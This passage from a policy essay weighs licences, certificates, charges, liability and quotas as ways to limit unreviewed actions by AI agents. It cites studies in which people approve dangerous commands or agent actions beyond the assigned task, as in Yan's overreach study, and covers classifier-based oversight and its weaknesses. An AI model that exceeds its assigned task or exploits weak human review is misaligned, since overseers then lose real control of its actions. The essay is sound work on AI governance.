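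*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If 400 deployers are registered, the register covers 40 per cent of the estimated 1,000.

Chance has little effect on the estimate with samples this large. If there really are 1,000 deployers and the samples are independent, the overlap will usually be between 285 and 315, which gives estimates from about 950 to 1,050.

A much bigger error arises when the same deployers are missing from both samples. If another 1,000 companies ran open-weight models on their own machines, didn't answer surveys, and let their agents use clerks' logins at the bank, none of them would appear on either list. The overlap would still be 300 and the estimate still 1,000, but the true number would be 2,000, and the register would cover 20 per cent of deployers, not 40. The estimate would also be too low if these companies were just less likely than others to appear on each list, because deployers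 that are easy to find would be over-represented on both, making the overlap too large.

The estimate can also be too high. If the survey reached mostly large companies and the bank served mostly small ones, the lists might share only 150 names, and the estimate would double to 2,000. Failing to notice that two names belong to the same company also raises the estimate.

Underestimates seem more likely in practice, because companies that want to hide would probably try to hide from everyone. Some important uses may also be hard to see even when nobody is hiding them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, compares several ways to monitor agent use. According to the study, model and agent providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses, and public listings of tools miss private ones. Compulsory surveys of regulated companies could cover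 some of these uses, but the results may arrive months or years late. An authority should therefore choose two sources that are unlikely to miss the same companies, and treat the estimate as a minimum.

The register can also cover a very different share of actions than of deployers. If the 400 registered deployers each take 10,000 unreviewed actions a day and the other 600 each take 1,000, the register covers 40 per cent of deployers but 87 per cent of the actions. If the two rates are swapped, it covers about 6 per cent of the actions.

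## Licences that limit how far an agent may act alone

An autonomy licence permits its holder to run an agent up to a stated level of autonomy. An authority could issue such licences without counting agents, but it would need a scale of levels and a way to place an agent on it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer both in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

The paper treats autonomy as something developers choose when they design an agent, separate from capability and from what it calls agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that does sums in the background all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy, but it can do little harm if its only tool is a calculator.

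### Five roles for the user

Each of the five levels is named after the role it leaves to the user. Feng and colleagues gave the examples in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control back and forth, and share a view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
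| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks before consequential actions, and the user can set when it must ask | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

At level 1, an insurance clerk would work through a claim herself and ask the agent to compare an invoice with usual prices. At level 2, they would divide the work, and she could take over any part of it. At level 3, the agent would handle most of the claim and ask for her judgement, perhaps on whether a garage's explanation is plausible. She could request changes but might not be able to take over. At level 4, the agent would stop only when it was stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5, she could only read the log and switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification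 Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, has adopted these levels.

The levels are a poor guide to how many actions go unreviewed. Only level 1 requires the user to start or approve each action. If nobody had classed a $400 payment as consequential, a level 3 agent could consult the clerk about its plan in the morning and then pay 500 garages without asking again. A level 4 agent told to ask before every payment would make no unreviewed payments. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so software could do the approving. An authority that wanted human review would have to require it in the licence.

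Level 4 also depends on the agent knowing when to ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Anthropic's data from half a million sessions with its coding agent are somewhat more encouraging, since the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company acknowledges the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A licence would be safer if it listed the actions that need approval and software outside the model enforced the list.

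### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. The third party could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will behave at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The third party then runs its own private tests. If the results support the case, it issues the certificate. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a better case.

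The certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, instructions and tools) and its operating environment. Other developers and agents can read it. Feng and colleagues intend it partly to help these readers predict which agents will work well together, since a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions. The certificate would become a licence if the law prohibited running an agent without one.

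The certificate covers one specification and one environment because changing either can change how the agent behaves. If the insurer connects its claims agent to the bank, for example, a mistake that used to produce a bad recommendation can now produce a bad payment, which the original tests didn't cover. The developer would have to submit the new version and an updated case to renew the certificate, though the review could be quicker for a minor change. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should also be specific to the task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to pay for them. It also argues that certification should be stricter for actions that are irreversible or financially significant.

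### Finding an agent's level by test

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluators choose a set of tasks and a passing score, and first run the agent alone. If it reaches the score on all the main tasks, they class it as level 5. If it fails, they run it again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4. If it fails again, the user can also give advice, as at level 3, and so on. The user records their help, and when the agent passes, the evaluators assign a level based on that record. Finding that an agent belongs at level 1 could take five rounds, so the evaluators may start at the level they expect and move up or down.

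The scores below are invented. The claims agent has to handle simple glass claims and disputed claims, and the passing score is 90 per cent.

| Round | Help available | Glass claims | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 96% | 62% |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 97% | 78% |
| 3 | Advice as well | 98% | 92% |

The agent passes both in the third round, so it is at level 3. If the certificate covered only glass claims, the same agent would be at level 5. With a passing score of 75 per cent, it would be at level 4 for both kinds of claim. The result therefore depends heavily on choices somebody must make before the test, and a developer would want to influence them.

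Luck also affects the score, especially on a short test. If the test included 50 disputed claims, an agent that gets 88 per cent right in the long run would score at least 92 per cent (46 right) about one time in four. With 500 claims, it would score that high less than one time in a hundred.

Feng and colleagues say autonomy is a design choice, but the test also partly measures skill. It would detect an agent designed to wait for approval, because that agent would stall in the first round. But it would also place an agent at level 3 if the agent was just too weak to manage alone. A better model would then raise the agent's level without anybody deciding to give it more freedom. Passing without help also doesn't show that an agent should act alone. The claims agent gets 4 per cent of glass claims wrong, and the test doesn't measure what those errors cost.

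### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, uses separate scales for an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where people carry out the work and call on the agent for single tasks, to A5, where people set policies and the agent does the rest. The paper compares this separation to a company in which an employee may be able to do something but still need a manager's approval.

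Reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling on allowed autonomy. Then they ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the actions can be reversed and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues think Feng and colleagues describe the human roles clearly but don't provide a way to assess capability or to reason about the consequences of choosing a level.

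Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its sub-agents is at C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several steps, so the whole system is rated C4. The company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a careless repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is at C3, but the company only lets it give advice, because installing the wrong equipment down a well can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either system made mistakes, and they leave for later the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

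This is closer to how a licence should work, because the test result sets an upper limit and permission is a separate decision. But at ExxonMobil, the organisation that benefits from the agent also decides how much freedom it gets. Zheng and colleagues define allowed autonomy by the accountability the organisation is willing to accept. An insurer that licensed its own agent would have no reason to consider the harm to policyholders and garages, but an outside authority could take that harm into account.

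The authority would also have to settle on one scale, because existing scales define the same level differently. At ExxonMobil, an A3 agent works under supervision, though it may act without approval if there is some way to limit the damage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an A3 agent as one that carries out consequential actions by itself within set limits, and reserves A4 for agents that can also delegate to other agents. The distinction between A3 and A4 would be useful in a licence, since an agent that can start sub-agents can multiply its unsupervised actions.

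### When the test no longer fits the agent

An assisted evaluation shows how much help an agent needs, but users may give it less. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. But *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. An evaluator testing the default settings would have seen much more human involvement than many users provided.

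One answer is to license each deployment with its settings locked. Claude Code already lets a company's administrators fix the mode for everyone. An insurer's licence could require approval for every payment above $1,000, and the insurer's payment software could refuse any such payment without approval. Such a licence would be much harder to enforce on someone who runs an agent on her own laptop.

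Agents also change after certification. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Each action is now checked by a classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and risky, rather than by the user. The change didn't require a new model, but many users who used to approve actions now approve very few.

Feng and colleagues would require renewal after such changes. If a developer updated its model every two months and ten insurers used it, the certifier would face 60 renewals a year, not counting those for added tools. All ten certificates would also lapse on the same day unless the developer kept the old version running, and the insurers might no longer have enough staff to settle claims by hand. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) suggests a grace period and fallback procedures for agents whose certificates are suspended,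 but concedes that no formal protocol exists for suspension, renewal or revocation.

Automatic checks could reduce the work. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents a level for one class of task when their test results are good enough. The agent would automatically drop to a lower level if repeated tests or evidence from actual use later crossed a set threshold, for example after a model upgrade. This suits programming because software can run many of the tests. It suits insurance claim refusals less well, because a mistake may only be discovered on appeal months later.

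### Whether people read what they approve

A level 4 agent is effectively a level 5 agent if its approver doesn't read the requests. To see how well people review requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to use Anthropic's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

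Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may do better in their own work. Anthropic also used the result to justify removing the requests. But its usage data are worrying too, because Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove much by itself. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when they have a real choice to make.

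People who don't work in software also approve agent actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants in one group had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved those seven 40 per cent of the time.

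Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Feng and colleagues require similar control at level 4, where the user sets when the agent must ask. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. People in all the groups reported feeling highly in control.

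Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the two figures are 32 and 61 per cent, so the gap remains. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people in the second group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Yan also assigned some late recruits to the second group without randomising.

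Even people who try to check an agent's work can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was similar across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Better approval requests might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The effort it takes to refuse a request matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A clerk who can approve a payment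 with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it will probably approve too many.

Other studies are more favourable to human review. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which a clerk approving payments rarely does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.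 Supervising also took more of their attention.

Human approval can work, but probably not when someone with little at stake faces dozens of similar requests. A licence could require fewer approvals, from people who know the work. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses this provision. An authority could go further and measure the bias by having insurers mix false payment requests in with real ones, then suspend the licence if clerks caught too few. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of weapons.

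Anthropic's auto mode uses a software classifier, instead of a person, to check an agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, a rule requiring human approval would have let through 910 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for auto mode. That is a strong argument against such a rule if the aim is to prevent harmful actions. But no person supervises the actions that auto mode clears, and a flaw in the classifier could affect all its users at once. For code, preventing harm should probably take priority over human supervision. For large payments and refused claims, an authority could require both human approval and a software check, which would also keep some people practised at reviewing these decisions.

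### Why licences leave the total open

Suppose each of the ten insurers is licensed to settle claims under $1,000 without review, and together they let 78,000 actions a day through. The next year, five more insurers get licences, and all fifteen handle twice as many claims. The total rises to 234,000 a day, even though every insurer has complied with its licence. A filing duty such as China's for high-risk sectors would also allow this increase.

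A licence could even increase total autonomy. If holding one helped an insurer defend itself in court, the insurer's expected harm from each unchecked action might fall from 30 cents to 25. At that level, all ten insurers in the earlier example stopped checking.

A licence can keep the total number of unreviewed actions of one kind at zero by requiring approval every time, provided that someone actually reviews each action. An ordinary licence can't cap the total at a higher number, because it limits neither how often an agent acts nor how many licences are issued. If there were *n* licences and each allowed at most *q* unreviewed actions a day, the daily total couldn't exceed *nq*.

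Capping the total would require limiting both the number of licences and the volume each one allows, because an insurer with one licence could otherwise run more copies of its agent or take over a competitor's claims. Some vehicle permits similarly limit the size of a fleet. Ten licences for 8,000 unreviewed actions a day each would keep the total to 80,000, but someone would have to count the actions and decide which ten insurers get a licence.

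## Charges on unsupervised actions

A licence determines what an insurer's agent may do alone, but not how often. Charging the insurer for each unreviewed action would reduce the total number of these actions. Insurers could still skip review wherever they liked, so no authority would have to decide which insurer should do less.

The idea comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when some of the harm from an activity falls on people outside it. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the damage from smoke will burn too much coal. A tax equal to the damage makes him act as if the damage were his own. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys possible AI taxes and gives the usual rule that the rate should equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. The charge excludes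 harm to the firm itself, because the firm already has a reason to avoid it.

### What a charge does to one decision

Suppose an agent's payment has a 0.1 per cent chance of costing outsiders $2,000, so the expected harm is $2. A clerk can review the payment for $1 and catch 80 per cent of the errors, which reduces the expected harm to 40 cents. If the firm bears none of this harm, it saves $1 by skipping the review.

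Now an authority charges $2 for an unreviewed payment and 40 cents for a reviewed one. The firm reviews the payment, because the $1 review and the 40-cent charge total $1.40, which is less than $2. If a review cost $3, the firm would skip it and pay the $2 charge rather than spend $3.40. That would be the right choice for everyone, since the review would prevent only $1.60 of harm. A rule requiring approval of every payment would force the firm to spend the $3 anyway.

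A problem arises when the firm can get the lower rate without the review, for example by paying a clerk perhaps 5 cents to click "approve" without looking.

| Option | Cost of checking | Charge | Firm's total | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Real review | $1.00 | $0.40 | $1.40 | $0.40 |
| Sham review | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.45 | $2.00 |

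The firm chooses the sham review. Outsiders are no better off than with no review, and the firm has wasted 5 cents. The authority couldn't detect the sham from its receipts. If the ten insurers' agents took 100,000 such actions a day, it would collect $40,000 a day whether the clerks stopped four-fifths of the errors or none of them. Outsiders would lose $40,000 a day if the clerks stopped four-fifths, and $200,000 if they stopped none. This can happen without any insurer planning it, because people easily slide into approving actions without reading them.

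Fines could help deter sham reviews. A real review costs 95 cents more than a sham, so if inspectors examine one record in a thousand and always recognise a false one, the fine has to exceed $950 per false record. If they recognise only half of the false records they examine, it has to exceed $1,900.

It might be better to base the lower rate on results. The authority could use planted false payment requests, as a licence might, and charge each firm according to the share its clerks missed. A firm whose clerks caught 80 per cent would be charged the 40-cent rate, one whose clerks caught 10 per cent would be charged $1.80, and a sham review would earn no reduction. This only works if the planted requests resemble real errors and clerks can't tell which ones are planted. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar idea, tax reductions for AI systems that score well on safety tests, and warn that firms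 may satisfy the tests while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

### Finding the right rate

The charge needs to reflect the marginal harm of an unchecked action, not just its direct cost to outsiders. In the earlier example of ten insurers, an unchecked action cost the insurer 30 cents and outsiders 20 cents, and errors spread because later actions built on them. The insurers let 78,000 actions a day through unchecked, when the best total was about 33,000. A charge of 20 cents per unchecked action lowers the total only to about 56,000.

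The reason is that each extra unchecked action also makes the others more harmful. If *g* is the basic harm to outsiders, β is the rate at which errors spread and *a* is the best share to leave unchecked, the right charge is

*t* = *g*(1 + 2β*a*)

With *g* at 20 cents, β at 1.5 and *a* at one third, this comes to 40 cents, which does bring the total down to 33,000.

A charge can be useful without being exact. An average action costs about $1.06 with no charge, 95 cents with the 20-cent charge and 92 cents with the 40-cent one, including the cost of checking and the harm to everyone. The 20-cent charge, half the right amount, therefore removes about three-quarters of the avoidable loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same pattern for their tax on automation. The loss grows with the square of the gap between what firms do and what would be best, so the first reductions in that gap bring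 the largest gains.

### What existing proposals would tax

Nobody appears to have proposed a charge specifically on unsupervised actions. Faivre and Cen cover taxes on electricity, water, tokens, computing power, AI services and profits, but none of these depends on whether a person reviewed what an agent did.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, want to replace the tax revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over work people now do. They would tax tokens when consumers buy them and exempt business use, much as a value-added tax does, while people remain the main consumers. The ten insurers would therefore owe nothing for their claims agents, but a policyholder would owe tax if she paid for a chatbot to explain her rejection letter.

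The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, because a tax on what businesses use distorts how they produce, but that isn't an argument against a corrective charge. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave corrective taxes aside, and they list taxing harm to others as a standard lesson of public finance.

They would keep taxes on computing power mostly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. In their simplest model of that stage, the best tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. This tax rate does not depend on how much harm the systems do.

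Other writers want to tax computing to correct environmental harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists three possible bases for a charge: data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations each company uses. Faivre and Cen add the burden on neighbours. In Ohio, for example, a utility told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. An electricity tax suits this problem because meters already record the use. But it would penalise an insurer for adding a second AI model to check the first one's payments, because the check would use more electricity.

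Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a genuine Pigouvian tax, but what it corrects is lost consumer demand. A firm that automates a task already bears ℓ/*N* of the ℓ in sales that its sector of *N* firms loses, so the tax should cover the rest:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

In one of their illustrations, workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 per cent of lost wages elsewhere, so ℓ is 35 per cent of the wage. For a task that used to cost $10 in wages, in a sector with ten firms, the tax would be $3.15. They show that a tax on profits doesn't change the most profitable level of automation, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides. A universal basic income doesn't change it either.

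Their tax requires data on how much each firm automates, which they think an authority could get from payroll records, compulsory reports and audits of purchases. The revenue could pay for retraining, and if that raised displaced workers' pay, ℓ would shrink and so would the tax. If those workers ended up earning more than before, the tax in the model would become a subsidy to automation, even if nobody supervised the agents. The tax might still slightly slow the loss of human review by discouraging insurers from dismissing the clerks who do it.

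The closest proposal to a charge on conduct comes from Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer at the University of Michigan. His *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers tax incentives to discourage copyright infringement and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In Michigan Law's *Regulating Autonomous AI Through Taxation*, he describes treating an AI agent as a legal person separate from the company behind it, whose tax would depend partly on scores for its behaviour. He worries most about who would set the scores, and would prefer an outside agency to the tax authority.

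The scores could in principle include whether the agent waited for human review. But the scheme is meant to give the AI itself a reason to behave, so, like the fines on A-corps, it depends on agents responding to losing money, whereas a charge on the insurer depends only on the insurer responding.

A flat tax on every request to a model would be simpler, but the blogger TheZvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, expects it to backfire. Users would replace many cheap requests to small models with a few to the most powerful model available, since each request would have to be worth the tax. They might also pack whole loops of work into one request. Users could avoid a charge on unsupervised actions the same way if it counted the agent's own steps, but not if the bank counted payments, because a script that made ten thousand payments would be charged for each one.

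| What the tax falls on | Harm it tracks | What a firm pays if it stops reviewing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bought by consumers | None, since the aim is revenue | No more than before |
| Electricity or computing power | Strain on the grid, higher bills, emissions | No more than before |
| Automated tasks | Sales that rivals lose when workers lose pay | More, if it dismisses the reviewers |
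| An agent's behaviour scores | Whatever the scores cover | More, if the scores cover review |
| Unreviewed actions | Errors that a review would have caught | More for every payment |

### How France and Italy taxed cancelled orders

The closest real precedent for taxing machines' individual actions comes from stock markets. High-frequency trading programs place orders and cancel most of them within a fraction of a second. In 2012 France began taxing traders who cancelled or changed more than 80 per cent of their orders within half a second, at 0.01 per cent of the value of the orders above that threshold. Italy followed in 2013 with a rate of 0.02 per cent and a threshold of 60 per cent.

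The French tax applied only to firms operating in France and exempted market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. It raised almost no revenue. Its effect on markets is hard to isolate because France introduced a 0.2 per cent tax on purchases of large French companies' shares on the same day.

Italy also combined its levy with a tax on share purchases, so a change in trading after either reform could have come from the purchase tax, the tax on cancellations or both. Exemptions are also difficult, because market makers routinely cancel many orders to update their offers when prices move. Taxing them could discourage a useful activity, but an exemption would leave some of the most active programs untaxed.

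Both taxes applied to something that was easy to count but only loosely related to harm. A cancellation meant to mislead other traders was taxed the same as one that followed a change in price. A charge on unreviewed actions would have the same flaw if it charged as much for sending a reminder as for making a payment. Fixed thresholds are also easy to get around, since a program could avoid the half-second rule by waiting slightly longer.

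### Paying after the harm

Liability makes a firm pay for harm without anyone having to count actions or reviews. Suppose the firm in the payments example must pay the full $2,000 whenever an error hurts an outsider. Skipping the review then costs it $2 on average, a real review $1.40 and a sham review $2.05. The firm chooses the real review, and nobody has to check whether the clerk was reading. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios liability does better than restrictions imposed in advance, though he is not comparing liability with a charge there.

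Liability works less well when victims don't seek compensation. If only one in four recovers the loss, skipping the review costs the firm 50 cents and a real review costs it $1.10, so it stops reviewing. Recovery rates this low seem likely for small harms such as a wrongly refused $200 claim, which few people would take to court.

It also works less well when firms are too optimistic. A firm that believes the risk is 0.02 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent expects to pay 40 cents without review and $1.08 with review. A charge set in advance depends on the authority's beliefs about harm to outsiders rather than the firm's, but the authority may be wrong too. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that Pigouvian taxes don't produce the best outcome when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They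 propose something closer to a licence than a tax, in which the regulator first decides whether an AI system needs a limited trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

A firm also can't pay more than it has. If an agent could cause $50 million of damage and its owner has $5 million, the owner faces at most a tenth of the loss. Compulsory liability insurance would fill this gap, and the premium would act much like a Pigouvian charge. It might even work better, because an insurer loses money when it is fooled into charging too little, while a tax office doesn't. An insurer that charged 40 cents for a payment with a sham review would lose $1.60 on average, so it would have a strong reason to find out whether the clerks were reading.

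Shared models are a serious problem for this arrangement. With 78,000 unchecked payments a day, liability insurers would pay out about $156,000 a day if errors were independent, but $156 million in a single day if a flaw in a shared model spoiled every payment. Insurers would need large reserves or would exclude such failures from cover. If they excluded these failures, the premium would no longer reflect the harm that most concerns people worried about total autonomy.

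For some agents there may be nobody to sue or insure. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* discusses an August 2026 essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson on "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. An agent can become untethered by accident if its creator dies, or if its owner is a shell company with no assets. Cowen and Pearson ask whether requiring such agents to hold capital could be a way to govern them. Victims would then have something to claim against, but a $50,000 deposit covers only 25 errors of $2,000 each, and somebody would have to turn away agents without a deposit.

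### When a charge is enough

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology, and society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage.

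Suppose the new technology raises a sector's output by 10 per cent now and its output grows by 2 per cent a year, while the old technology doesn't improve. After a disaster, the new technology would do yearly damage worth 1.6 times the sector's old output, also growing by 2 per cent a year, and there is an even chance that the sector would be unable to stop using it. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, it is best in the model to wait until the yearly chance of disaster falls below about 0.55 per cent. With growth of 4 per cent, the threshold drops to about 0.29 per cent. The more promising technology is worth waiting longer for because it would do more damage if it went wrong, and a short delay would sacrifice little compared with its later benefits.

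Taxes can produce the right pace in this model if each sector has its own rate. A uniform tax generally can't, partly because the sectors that do the most public damage aren't always those where firms stand to lose most. A uniform charge on unsupervised actions has a similar problem. If the charge were 50 cents, a firm would spend 20 cents checking a harmless reminder, but not $1 checking a payment with $2 of expected harm. Where separate rates aren't feasible, Acemoglu and Lensman find that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough can help. They advise caution about their results, which depend on the model's assumptions.

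The ten insurers could lose the ability to return quickly to human review if they all stop training claims handlers. Each unreviewed action adds slightly to this risk as well as to the number of errors, and a charge based only on errors would leave the risk out.

A charge in one country could also drive work abroad. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on data centres to push computing to places with lower taxes, and think taxes on consumption are harder to escape by moving. A charge on unreviewed actions could likewise apply where the action takes effect. A payment to an Ohio garage would then incur the charge even if the agent ran in Ireland. This works less well when only the finished product crosses the border. A foreign firm could let its agents do months of unreviewed work, then sell the resulting report to an Ohio customer at a lower price than a local firm that paid the charge.

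Rare, very large harms are the hardest to price. Suppose an unreviewed action has a tiny chance of setting off a $10 billion failure. The right charge is $10 if that chance is one in a billion, but 10 cents if it is one in a hundred billion. The ten insurers' agents take 78,000 unchecked actions a day, or about 28 million a year, and would take some 35 years to reach a billion. Even a full year without a failure would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, chances above roughly one in 9.5 million. Any charge from nothing to about $1,050 per action would be consistent with that record.

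Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative, and they doubt that every harm should have a price. A charge on discriminatory refusals, for instance, would imply that a firm may discriminate as long as it pays. For such harms, an authority would do better to require real approval or forbid the action. A charge is better suited to frequent, modest errors, such as mistaken payments, where claims records can show what an unreviewed action costs other people.

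## Quotas on agent activity in a sector

A quota limits how many unreviewed actions firms' agents can take, whereas a charge sets a price per action and lets firms decide how many to take. If an authority allowed the ten insurers 50,000 unreviewed actions a day between them, the total would not exceed 50,000 even if their agents became cheaper and more reliable, as long as somebody could count the actions and stop any above the limit.

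### Forms a quota could take

Most limits on agents would restrain something without capping the total.

| What the authority limits | Example | How the sector's total could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in operation | 500 running copies per insurer | Each copy does more work |
| Actions per hour | 325 unreviewed actions an hour per insurer | More insurers start using agents |
| Agents per supervisor | Ten agents for each clerk on duty | The agents act faster, or insurers hire more clerks |
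| Share of decisions without review | At most half | Insurers handle more claims |
| Unreviewed actions across the sector, with permits that firms can trade | 50,000 a day | It can't, if the count is right |

An hourly limit reduces the damage agents can do before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a flaw in a shared model starts to spoil every payment at midnight, and somebody notices two hours later. With only a daily quota of 78,000, fast agents could have sent the whole day's payments unchecked by then. With a limit of 325 an hour for each insurer, they would have sent 6,500 in total.

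A firm can easily meet a limit on the unreviewed share of its actions without reducing the number it leaves unreviewed. An insurer that takes 10,000 actions a day and leaves 7,800 unreviewed could get the share down to half by also sending 5,600 trivial reminders a day and having clerks glance at each one.

A limit on agents per supervisor doesn't ensure that supervisors review the agents' work. A clerk in charge of ten agents that each take 100 actions an hour has less than four seconds for each action. But the limit does require insurers to keep people on duty who know the work, which matters if the worry is that nobody could take over from the agents. An inspector can also check compliance fairly easily by comparing the staff rota with the number of agents running.

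### When a limit beats a charge

If an authority knew exactly what restraint costs firms, it could get the same result from a charge or a quota. It could set the right charge and let firms respond, or predict their response and set the quota at that level. The choice matters when the authority is unsure of the costs. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better on average.

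Weitzman wrote about producing something good, such as clean air. For agents, the quantity *q* is therefore the number of unreviewed actions that firms give up, either by having a person review them or by not taking them. *C* is what this costs the firms, and *B* is the harm it prevents. The advantage of a charge over a quota is

Δ = (σ² / 2*C*″²)(*C*″ + *B*″)

*C*″ is the rate at which the cost of giving up one more action rises as firms give up more of them. *B*″ is the rate at which the harm prevented by giving up one more action changes as firms give up more. It is negative because the first actions firms give up prevent the most harm. σ² is the average squared error in the authority's estimate of the cost of giving up one more action, a measure of its uncertainty about that cost.

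The fraction in front is always positive, so a charge is better than a quota if the cost of restraint rises more steeply than the harm, and worse if the harm rises more steeply.

Suppose the ten insurers have stopped reviewing altogether, so that 100,000 actions a day go through, and the authority wants to halve that (all the numbers here are invented). It expects giving up the 50,000th action to cost the insurers $1, but the true cost is equally likely to be 80 cents or $1.20. The cost of giving up one more action rises by 2 cents with every thousand given up. A charge of $1 per action would make the insurers give up 60,000 actions if the true cost is 80 cents and 40,000 if it is $1.20. A quota would make them give up 50,000 in either case.

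If every unreviewed action does $1 of harm, however many there are, *B*″ is zero and the charge is better than the quota by $1,000 a day. When restraint is cheap, the charge leads insurers to give up another 10,000 actions at an average cost of 90 cents, and each prevents $1 of harm. When restraint is expensive, they let through 10,000 that would have cost $1.10 each to stop. If instead every further thousand unreviewed actions raise the harm from one more by 6 cents, *B*″ is −0.06 and the quota is better by $2,000 a day.

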